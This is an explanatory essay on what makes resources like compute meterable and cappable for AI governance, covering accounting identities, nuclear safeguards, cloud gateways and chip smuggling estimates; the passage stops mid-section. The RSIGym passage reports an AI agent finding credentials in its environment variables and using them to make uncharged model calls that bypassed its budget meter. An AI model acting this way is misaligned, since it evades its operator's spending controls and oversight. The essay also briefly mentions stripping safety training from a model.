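# What makes a resource meterable: quantifiability, detectability and excludability

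## What a cap on a resource requires

A resource cap is an enforced upper limit on how much of something an actor may hold or use. Governments cap fishing catches and carbon emissions, and employers cap spending on company cards. In AI safety and governance, the same idea applies to agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps to reach a goal. A resource here is anything an agent can acquire or use that expands what it can do, such as computing power, money, electricity, a network connection, or perhaps the goodwill of the people it deals with.

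Every cap depends on a meter, a procedure that gives a trusted number for how much of the resource an actor holds or uses. Most houses have a meter for electricity, but there is no comparable meter for goodwill. A few properties explain much of this difference. A resource is quantifiable if it has a unit in which people can add, compare and check amounts. It is detectable if an outsider can notice someone's possession or use of it without the user's help. It is excludable if somebody can prevent a given actor from using it.

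### Why anyone would cap resources

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot will try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess. He called tendencies like this resource-seeking "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The idea, now called instrumental convergence, appeals to people designing limits because an agent's final goals are hard to establish. If many goals depend on the same means, a limit on those means might hold whatever the goal turns out to be.

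Philosophers have since narrowed the claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a means can help with many goals without agents pursuing it, or pursuing it to any great degree; money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that nobody can rank all of an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The prediction that agents will pursue power is stronger for those with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most of this criticism does not undermine the case for a cap, which assumes only that dangerous courses of action consume a lot of the capped resource, not that the agent will hoard it. Tarsney's result is more of a problem.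 If no single scale of power covers every goal, then probably no single resource does either, and a cap on one leaves open plans that use others.

### The steps of a cap

Suppose a water board wants to limit each farm in a valley to 10,000 cubic metres of water a year. It has to choose a unit, detect the water each farm draws, add up each farm's total, compare that total with the limit, and stop a farm from drawing more once it reaches the limit.

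The board can choose a unit only if the resource is quantifiable. Cubic metres work because one is as good as another for irrigation. If the board had counted pumps instead, a farm could have stayed within its limit by buying bigger pumps, so the unit has to measure what the board wants to limit. Where no unit exists, the scheme fails early and visibly because nobody can write down the limit.

Finding the water requires detectability, and a failure here is much harder to notice. If a farmer draws water from an unregistered borehole under the barn, that water never enters the board's figures. The reported total looks fine and gives the board no reason to look for the borehole.

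To add up water use, the board again needs a common unit, and it must also know which holdings belong together. A farmer who also registers wells in the names of three cousins can keep each holding within the limit and take four times the allowance. To compare the total with the limit, the board needs a measurement error smaller than the excess it hopes to catch. A meter that may be off by 20 per cent cannot show that a farm is 5 per cent over.

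A regulator can refuse use beyond the cap only if the resource is excludable. A water board can lock a valve, but it cannot stop rain from falling on a particular field. Without the power to refuse, even a perfectly accurate meter can only record that the cap was exceeded. That record may still support a fine or a prosecution, which has some deterrent effect on a farmer but less on an actor that does not fear fines.

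A concentrated supply is not strictly necessary for a cap, but it makes detecting, measuring and restricting use easier. If the whole valley draws its water from one reservoir, the board can measure the water and refuse access at a single gate. Advocates of capping compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, base their case on compute being detectable, excludable and quantifiable and having a concentrated supply.

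### Excludability and rivalry

Economists pair excludability with rivalry, which asks whether one actor's use leaves less for others. Crossing the two gives four kinds of goods.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an apple | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Hard to exclude** | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea | Public good: the beam of a lighthouse |

A cap on a resource depends on excludability, which makes it possible to refuse access, and on rivalry, which makes the resource easier to count. Apples are rival, so if one grocer has more of them, some orchard or wholesaler has fewer, and an inspector can trace the difference. Computer files are not rival, because copying one gives a person a file without taking one from anybody else. The owner of a club good, which is excludable but not rival, can therefore cap admissions, queries or hours of access,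 but has trouble capping how much of the good exists once members can make copies. Biologists can estimate a fish stock and a ministry can set a quota in tonnes, but it is hard to keep additional boats from going out to fish.

A resource can move from one cell to another. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) recounts how the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom treated both properties as matters of degree, and how excludability depends on existing technology and institutions. For example, a broadcaster that scrambles its signal turns a public good into a club good, and anyone who publishes the descrambling key reverses the change. Any judgment about whether someone can exclude an actor from a resource therefore holds only for the tools and laws now in place.

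### The accounting identity

Behind every meter of a stock lies the same piece of bookkeeping:

opening stock + inflow − outflow − closing stock = unaccounted quantity

The first three terms come from an earlier count and the records kept since, and together they give the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The closing stock comes from a fresh count. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 chips on the first of January, receives 300 during the year and ships out 120. Its book inventory is 1,180. In December the staff count 1,172, which leaves 8 unaccounted for. The gap alone doesn't show whether somebody scrapped the chips without the paperwork, miscounted, or took them home.

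Nuclear inspectors have used this sum for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material, calls the result "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB and PE are the beginning and ending physical inventories, and X and Y are increases and decreases. US regulations in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, call the same calculation "inventory difference".

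The IAEA distinguishes between countable items and bulk material, a distinction that also matters for other resources. Where a site holds countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Where a plant processes material in bulk, inspectors expect some discrepancy because weighing and sampling are never exact. When a facility closes its material balance, the IAEA expects a relative standard deviation of 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 per cent for separate waste storage. On a balance of 1,000 kilograms, 1 per cent is 10 kilograms, so a loss of 4 kilograms could not be distinguished from measurement error.

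Repeated counts help detect a steady theft, but slowly. The agency also tracks the running sum of MUF over successive periods, and a steady loss grows faster in that sum than random error does. If the errors in each period are independent, a thief who takes 4 kilograms every period will have 100 kilograms after 25 periods, when the standard deviation of the running sum is 50 kilograms. With one count a year, the loss would take 25 years to reach two standard deviations. Chips are far easier to account for than plutonium in solution because people can count them one by one.

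The identity also cannot reveal a stock that nobody declared, however precise the measurements are. It only exposes losses from a declared stock. If the warehouse manager buys 50 chips off the books and keeps them in another building, neither the records nor the December count changes, and the unaccounted quantity is still 8. One remedy is to compare both ends of each transfer, as IAEA staff do when they match what one site reports shipping against what another reports receiving. The seller's invoice for 50 chips would then have no matching entry in the warehouse's books. This works if sellers keep honest records and are few enough to check.

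### Holdings, rates and totals

A cap can apply to a holding (the chips in a building), a rate of use (dollars per day) or a total over time (dollars spent since the start of a project). These are easy to confuse, but a cap on each guarantees something different.

A cap on holdings does not limit total use over time. An agent that runs 100 chips for a hundred days performs ten times the computation of one that runs them for ten days, and both comply with a limit of 100 chips. A rate cap also lets the total keep growing. A limit of $1,000 a day, for example, allows $365,000 a year. It does slow the agent down, which is useful if somebody is watching and can step in. Only a cap on the cumulative total limits total use, and it works only if the agent can't restart the count by opening a new account.

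A cap on a holding is the easiest to check, because an inspector can do it in one visit. Checking a cap on a rate takes an instrument that runs continuously, since a burst between two readings would otherwise go undetected. A cap on a total is the hardest to check, because it requires a complete record since the starting date, with every entry attributed to the right actor.

### The operator and the outside authority

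In the examples so far, a water board or an inspectorate does the metering, and as an outsider it has to discover what others hold. The argument for capping compute also involved an outsider, a government or treaty body that watches companies developing AI. Capping one particular agent, by contrast, is usually the job of its operator, who runs the agent and can read its logs and accounts.

The operator has already done most of the hard steps. It issued the agent's passwords, so it knows which accounts to add up, and it can cancel them. An outside authority has to work from declarations and spot checks. In nuclear safeguards, the facility operator takes the physical inventory, and the IAEA then verifies it by examining records, counting items, weighing samples and checking seals. Its inspectors also assess the facility operator's measuring equipment, because otherwise they would have to take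 its readings on trust.

A resource can therefore pass a test for one of these parties and fail it for the other. A company can see to the cent what an agent spends on its cloud account, while a regulator may not know that the agent exists. But if the agent opens its own account with a second cloud provider, the spending won't appear in the operator's books, though the provider will have an invoice for it. The provider is then a gateway, an intermediary that the resource must pass through and that can measure and refuse it. An authority with power over gateways may see what the operator has missed.

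Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, built something close to a complete meter from the operator's side. Their platform lets an AI agent do research on improving another AI model. The agent works in a small container without graphics processors and must send every substantial job (training a model, querying one, evaluating it, running code in a sandbox) to an outside service, using a single key issued for that run. Before running a job, the service checks the key's permissions and remaining budget with a central authorization service. It reports the cost when the job finishes, so the ledger doesn't depend on anything the agent reports. When the budget runs out, the platform halts any training under way, and the agent can do nothing more that costs money.

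This design includes every step of a cap. The unit is the dollar, and nobody has to search for holdings because the services are reachable only through the key. The ledger adds up the charges, a check before each call compares the total with the cap, and calls are rejected once the budget is spent. The cap applies to total spending, which was limited to $500 for each run on a benchmark in the main experiment. A run could in principle go slightly over the cap, because each call is charged after the work is done and a call that starts with a few cents left may cost more than that.

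The experiments tested the refusals only lightly. Four runs had a doubled budget of $1,000, and none exhausted it. In the main experiment, the six agents spent between 6.5 and 83.3 per cent of their combined allowances. The evidence on permissions is better. In a run without public network access, an agent tried to route an evaluation job to an endpoint in its own sandbox that would have recorded the incoming requests, and the platform's network rules blocked it.

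In one run, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, did get around the meter. Calls to the model that drives the research agent were billed separately from the $500, and the credentials for those calls were in the agent's container. Claude found them by listing its environment variables. It then wrote scripts that sent requests to about 14 models and read its remaining balance before and after each one. The balance did not change, which confirmed that the requests were not charged to it. By the time the researchers stopped the run, Claude had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents at list prices. The episode fits Omohundro's warning in his talk that a capable system will treat barriers as problems to solve, though he was speaking of barriers to self-modification.

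The sum was trivial, and moving the credentials would easily close the gap. A separate monitoring agent reading the run's full trajectory reported the scripts to Meng and colleagues. The budget ledger could not have revealed them, because its balance stays the same whether an agent is idle or drawing on another account.

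## The case for compute

The researchers who built RSIGym could meter their agent because they ran the services it used. But a government that wants to limit AI development has to count computing power in other people's buildings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the best-developed argument that a government could do this. It focuses mainly on the specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models.

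The case for compute is that the amount a developer uses strongly affects what its AI systems can do, and that governing it is feasible. A resource can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Skilled researchers matter a great deal. A few of them invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with about as much data and compute as others already had. But nobody has a way to meter skill. An inspector could easily count an AI company's office chairs, but capping their number would not slow AI development.

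### Why compute matters

By early 2024, the compute used to train notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. The number of operations a dollar could buy doubled every two to two and a half years, or less than a hundredfold over the period. Most of the rest came from developers spending more on larger clusters of chips.

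They kept spending because the results kept improving. Researchers have described the relationship with "scaling laws", in which a model's loss (its error on the task it is trained to do) falls roughly as a power of the training compute C:

loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b). The laws are less reliable for particular skills. Some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow, although some researchers attribute part of that suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring.

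Compute also limits how widely a developer can deploy a model. Running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, but serving many users takes thousands.

Sastry and colleagues give examples where the first claim fails. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 used. Another team used $200 and a single graphics processor to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) Meta had published. The chips in both cases could be counted like any others, but a cap high enough to allow ordinary computing would also have allowed these projects.

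### Detecting, withholding and counting chips

The argument for detectability is that outsiders have a good chance of noticing a project as large as a leading AI supercomputer. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, such a machine held tens of thousands of chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts and occupied a building as large as several football fields. It could cost billions of dollars, and its owner had to obtain permits and a large supply of power.

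A single server with eight chips, however, draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Detection depends on chips being clustered, so the argument weakens if developers learn to spread one training run across many small sites. The authors concede this, and also that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. Even when a data centre is in plain view, observers can't see what its computers are doing, and most large data centres mainly hold general-purpose hardware.

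Compute is excludable because whoever physically possesses a chip can decide who uses it. Users send the chip instructions over a network that the holder controls, so the holder can block a user's connection or unplug the machine. A hacker may steal some computation but loses access once the holder notices and responds. Compute is also rival, because each chip performs a limited number of operations per second and two users cannot use the same ones. Published data and algorithms, by contrast, can be used by many people at once and are hard to withhold.

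This power to exclude belongs to the holder of the chips, though, so a government has to rely on the holder to use it. If an AI company owns its chips, the holder may be the party the government wants to exclude. The government can order the company to stop, or it can prevent the sale in the first place. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that would need a regulator to renew a digital licence periodically. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors on that paper, describes chips that could form fast connections with only a small number of others, but notes that such chips did not yet exist.

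Quantifiability is the most straightforward property. An inspector can count chips and look up their operations per second, memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory) and the bandwidth of their links to other chips. The links matter because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly.

A count of chips gives a capacity, whereas the size of a training run is a total. The usual unit for the total is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and a simple formula connects the two:

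total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. For the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, Sastry and colleagues use a peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second and assume 30 per cent utilisation. They use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training. On these figures, 20,000 H100s perform about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP a day and would take 39 days to reach the GPT-4 total. At 60 per cent utilisation, the chips would take half as long.

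An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the days elapsed can still calculate the maximum compute used by assuming 100 per cent utilisation. The true figure could be less than a third of that, and finding it takes data from inside the facility. The same chip can also have several speed ratings, because chips work faster when they use less precise numbers, and methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised.

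### A concentrated supply

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on very few companies. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processor design at over 90 per cent. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

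This concentration strengthens the other three properties. A manufacturer's delivery records, like the seller's invoice in the warehouse example, can lead an inspector to chips in a building that nobody would identify from the air. If a dominant supplier refuses to sell, the buyer has few alternatives. Counting is also easier because an inspector needs to know the specifications of only a few designs. New suppliers cannot enter the market quickly because the ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

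Chip manufacturing has become more concentrated since the paper appeared. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC held a record 72.5 per cent of the "pure-play" foundry market (factories that make chips for outside customers), according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). By Counterpoint Research's figures, TSMC's share rose from 69 per cent in late 2024 to 73 per cent in early 2026. Sastry and colleagues cited 74.3 per cent for TSMC and Samsung together, so TSMC alone now has nearly that much. Supply is also still tight. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes the quarter's record revenue partly to continued shortages of advanced capacity for AI and other high-performance processors.

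These percentages depend on how analysts define the market. IDC (2026), which uses a broader definition that includes companies manufacturing their own designs, expects TSMC's share to reach 44 per cent this year. None of the figures covers AI chips alone, where TSMC's position may be stronger. But TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released devices made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. Those devices were processors for laptops and phones, so they are weak evidence that data-centre chips could come from another source.

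The chip industry is concentrated today, but nothing about computation requires it to be. If fifty companies made advanced AI chips, each chip could still be counted and its holder could still unplug it, but an inspector would need honest delivery records from all fifty. A cap can also undermine the concentration it relies on. Sastry and colleagues warn that a country denied chips has more reason to build its own supply chain.

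### How the other inputs compare

Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other things that go into an AI model, and against the trained model itself.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectability** | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| **Excludability** | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Quantifiability** | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
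| **Supply concentration** | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, not measurements. Several of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and in their summary Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call readers' suspicion of bias "healthy". Compute also rates well on every criterion partly because the paper defines its subject as large clusters of data-centre chips. A gaming card in someone's home would surely not score "high" for detectability.

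Talent is hard to quantify because the available measures, such as citation counts, favour older researchers and vary between fields. Governments can influence where researchers work through visas and education subsidies, but civil liberties rightly limit how far they can go. Trained models score low for detectability even though they come from a small number of developers, because once a developer publishes a model or somebody steals it, a copy can run on relatively few chips almost anywhere.

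### The uranium analogy

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium to show that governments can control a dangerous technology through a physical input. Miners extract uranium ore, mills concentrate it into yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The product can fuel a power station or a bomb, depending on how enriched it is. Similarly, factories make chips, and developers use them to train models that may or may not be dangerous. Both processes are expensive and slow, and both have stages that can be monitored.

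Nuclear accounting needs a threshold, and the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to establish that nobody has diverted a significant quantity from a facility during the accounting period.

In the earlier example of a plutonium plant, the standard deviation of 10 kilograms is more than a significant quantity. Inspectors relying on the plant's books alone could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, which is one reason they also use seals and surveillance.

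Inspectors also have to discover a loss before someone can turn the missing material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors need to check more often when the conversion time is shorter.

A chip inspectorate would face the same two questions, of quantity and time, and the answers would depend on each other. On the earlier assumptions, a thief with 20,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in 39 days, whereas one with 2,000 would need 390. If both thefts took place just after an annual count, inspectors at the next count would discover the smaller one before its run finished, but the larger one more than ten months after its run had ended. Plutonium's physical behaviour is fixed, but the significant quantity of chips would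 keep falling, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

Some methods of cheating on nuclear inspections could also work in data centres. The IAEA's list includes dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the duration of an inspection. A data centre could fill its racks with broken chips, or truck in working ones for the day. Borrowing would be harder if inspectors checked serial numbers across sites, and Sastry and colleagues suggest giving each chip a unique identifier.

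Chips are easier to account for than bulk plutonium, and their supply chain is narrower than that of nuclear equipment. Each type of equipment on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production are done by only one company each.

Unlike uranium, chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to find at a border, and inspectors cannot use many of the instruments they use for nuclear material. An even bigger difference is that somebody who downloads a trained model's weights can skip the expensive training, while somebody who obtains a bomb design still needs the uranium. Nuclear controls also have a mixed political record. Sastry and colleagues credit them with contributing to a low rate of proliferation, but they took decades and several crises to develop, and North Korea still acquired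 weapons.

The paper also acknowledges that the analogy is inexact. Uranium becomes the product, whereas a chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches it. Inspectors who find every chip in its place know that nobody took any, but they need records of use to learn what the chips computed.

### Cloud providers as gateways

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which already keep such records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as governments use banks to detect money laundering. The providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules.

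Metering compute would require little new record keeping. Providers already log what hardware each customer rents and for how many hours so that they can bill for it, and customers can't easily falsify these records. Providers also monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep their equipment running. Their systems are generally designed so that they can't inspect customers' code or data.

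These records are enough for what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. Even without knowing what a customer is doing, a provider can calculate a compute budget by multiplying the number of chips the customer rents by their speed and the rental time. No single training run the customer does with that provider can exceed this budget.

Working out the type of job is harder. Training tends to keep many chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside world, while a model serving the public constantly exchanges data with the internet. On a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, automated classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

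Even if it did carry over, a 5 per cent error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that the customer should have reported. A classifier that misses 5 per cent of such runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other jobs would catch nine or ten of the runs and flag about 50 other jobs. That might be tolerable if a flag led only to a question for the customer, but not if it led straight to a report to the regulator or a shutdown.

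Compute providers can enforce a decision by closing a customer's account, which they already do for other reasons. They can control access more precisely than a ban on selling chips can, because they can also reduce it, restore it or make it conditional on an audit. But they cannot yet shut down one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

A developer can evade a provider's meter by splitting its work among several providers. Regulators would then need to combine the providers' records under a common standard. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

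Another difficulty is that some of the largest cloud companies develop AI themselves or have close partnerships with firms that do. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips. In that case the cloud provider is its own customer, and an outside authority would have to check its readings, as the IAEA checks a plant operator's instruments.

### Privacy, power and the proposed guardrails

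A system that can monitor and block computation creates its own dangers. Sastry and colleagues point out that computing now supports almost every part of people's lives, so monitoring it could expose private activity as well as trade secrets. Information that AI companies give regulators might leak to competitors or foreign governments. If regulators could disable chips remotely, an attacker, or even a misaligned AI system, might gain control of the mechanism.

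They also worry that controlling compute could concentrate power. Officials who decide who may use large amounts of compute could favour established companies or suppress dissent, and companies would have a strong incentive to capture the regulator. Requiring several parties to approve a large training run would prevent any one of them from acting alone, but would give each a veto over technical progress.

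The paper therefore proposes guardrails, the first of which is to exempt small-scale and non-AI computing. It estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and only about one in 400,000 of all chips. Controls could then concentrate on customers far larger than any household or university laboratory. The paper puts the cost of renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations, the general US reporting threshold at the time, at no less than $100 million. Its stated assumptions about chip speed, utilisation and price give about $520 million, which strengthens the case that the threshold would affect only very large customers.

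They also want regulators to collect as little information as possible, ideally through technology that confirms compliance without revealing anything else. Regulators should impose controls in advance only for harms, such as catastrophes, that nobody could compensate for afterwards. They should review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. Legislation should limit what regulators may demand, provide for judicial review and protect whistleblowers.

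The first guardrail protects ordinary users by leaving their computers unmetered, but this also makes a cap less reliable. As chips and algorithms improve, those computers will be able to do more of what the cap was meant to prevent. Sastry and colleagues expect many risky capabilities to come within reach of "ungovernable" compute eventually, and they recommend using the larger, governable clusters to develop defences before that happens.

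## How well the compute case has held up

Governments have tested parts of the compute case. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It has changed the rules several times, but for the most powerful chips they amount to a cap of roughly zero, so they show how well a government can find chips and withhold them. The European Union and California have passed laws that use the total number of operations used to train a model, which tests whether that number measures what lawmakers care about.

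### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a single newer chip can count as two or more. The median estimate would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's, with the rest of China's coming from legal imports and its own factories.

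Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total in two ways, one based on diversion from the supply chain and the other on resale in China.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases, taken from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other concerns chips that appear to be missing from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI hardware. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

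total smuggled = detected smuggling ÷ detection rate

Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent (a note in the same report gives 10 to 60). It drew on studies of other offences, which put detection at about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud.

If 130,000 H100-equivalents of detected smuggling remain after the discounts, the true total is about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 520,000 at 25 per cent and 1.3 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's own range for the diversion route is 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of about 530,000, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce most of that spread.

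The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for two American newspapers counted 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. For that year, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through middlemen, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

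The two medians are fairly close, but they are not fully independent. Both rely on public reporting about the same trade, and some chips are probably counted in both. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results from the two routes, which it acknowledges makes the final interval narrower. If the routes share an error, that interval is too narrow.

Earlier estimates provide only limited confirmation. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. However, Epoch AI's resale model borrows from that work. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found far less when it searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. It identified 56 restricted chips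 that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought over about half a year, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the trade, since they include only chips that the documents mention by name. Even so, most of the difference between its figures and Epoch AI's comes from inference.

Even the lower end of Epoch AI's range is a large number of untracked chips. But Sastry and colleagues' claim about detectability concerned leading AI supercomputers, which are hard to hide. Smugglers move chips by the crate, and CNAS reports that some labelled their shipments as tea or toys. A satellite may well spot the data centre where the chips end up, but an image of its roof doesn't show who made the processors or how they got there. The export controls have therefore exposed a weakness in tracing chips, but the argument that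 large data centres are hard to hide still stands.

Chips have been harder to trace than the small number of chipmakers led people to expect, because they pass through many firms after they are made. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre processors through distributors, server builders and cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, and individual chips become harder to follow once they are in servers. An inspector who wants complete delivery records needs them from all of these firms. The largest buyers are easier to monitor. In its methodology for tracking chip ownership, Epoch AI (2026) notes that four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre sales. A regulator could audit those few companies closely, but smugglers would then have a strong incentive to buy from other firms.

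Enforcement has also been thin. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, has an annual export enforcement budget of $55 million. Prosecutors have since become more active. RTTNews's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the US government says it has charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the current administration. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If the House agrees, more smuggling should come to light, so the number of known cases could rise even while the trade shrinks.

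None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Under the export rules, a Chinese developer could generally rent banned chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them from China over the network. The chips' owners could have cut off these customers at any time, but the law didn't require them to. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards ending such rentals for clusters large enough to train advanced models.

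### The Megaspeed figures

The Megaspeed case shows how the accounting identity works on real numbers, and how much can go wrong with them. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Thairath Online, relaying an investigation by Bloomberg, traces this count to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Bloomberg also reported, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. Taking the opening stock as zero, and assuming that Megaspeed recorded no sales or transfers out:

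0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000 unaccounted for

That is more than a third of everything imported. Processors are countable items, for which a nuclear inspector would expect a discrepancy of zero.

Nobody has proven that any of these chips went to China. Some may have been in warehouses that Nvidia had not yet visited, or on their way to a data centre. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 processors in November 2025 alone (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, citing later Bloomberg reporting). If these processors are among the 136,000 and arrived after Nvidia had finished its catalogue, they would explain about a third of the gap.

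Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, reported in NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links*, the company said that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months and that there was "no evidence of any violations". It called Bloomberg's article misleading and threatened to sue. The US government has not endorsed that account, and in November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that they were conducting a criminal investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Their statement referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

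Nvidia's replies show the problem with relying on a seller's records. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in its proper place. A month later it said it had checked further warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found there. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Stanciuc adds that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, and that Bloomberg found this count was 50,000 too low.

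Those 50,000 may or may not be the same chips as the ones missing from the catalogue. If they are, an inspector who relied on the seller's figure of 86,000 purchases would have found 86,000 processors and ended the inquiry. The gap appears only because customs officers kept a separate record of what crossed the border. But customs records have problems too. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies 'illegal transfer of AI chips' to China* cites a New York Times count, from a commercial trade database, of $4.8 billion in purchases by a Malaysian sister company between June 2024 and February 2026. That total is similar to Bloomberg's but covers different dates and perhaps different companies, so an auditor could not use one to check the other without matching individual shipments.

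The 50,000 chips also affect the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI lists them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, some 40 per cent of its alleged total, because it assumes most of them are newer models. Its simulation allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. If investigators find the chips in a warehouse, the evidence for large-scale smuggling will be considerably weaker and depend mainly on the Supermicro indictment.

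### Checking where a chip is

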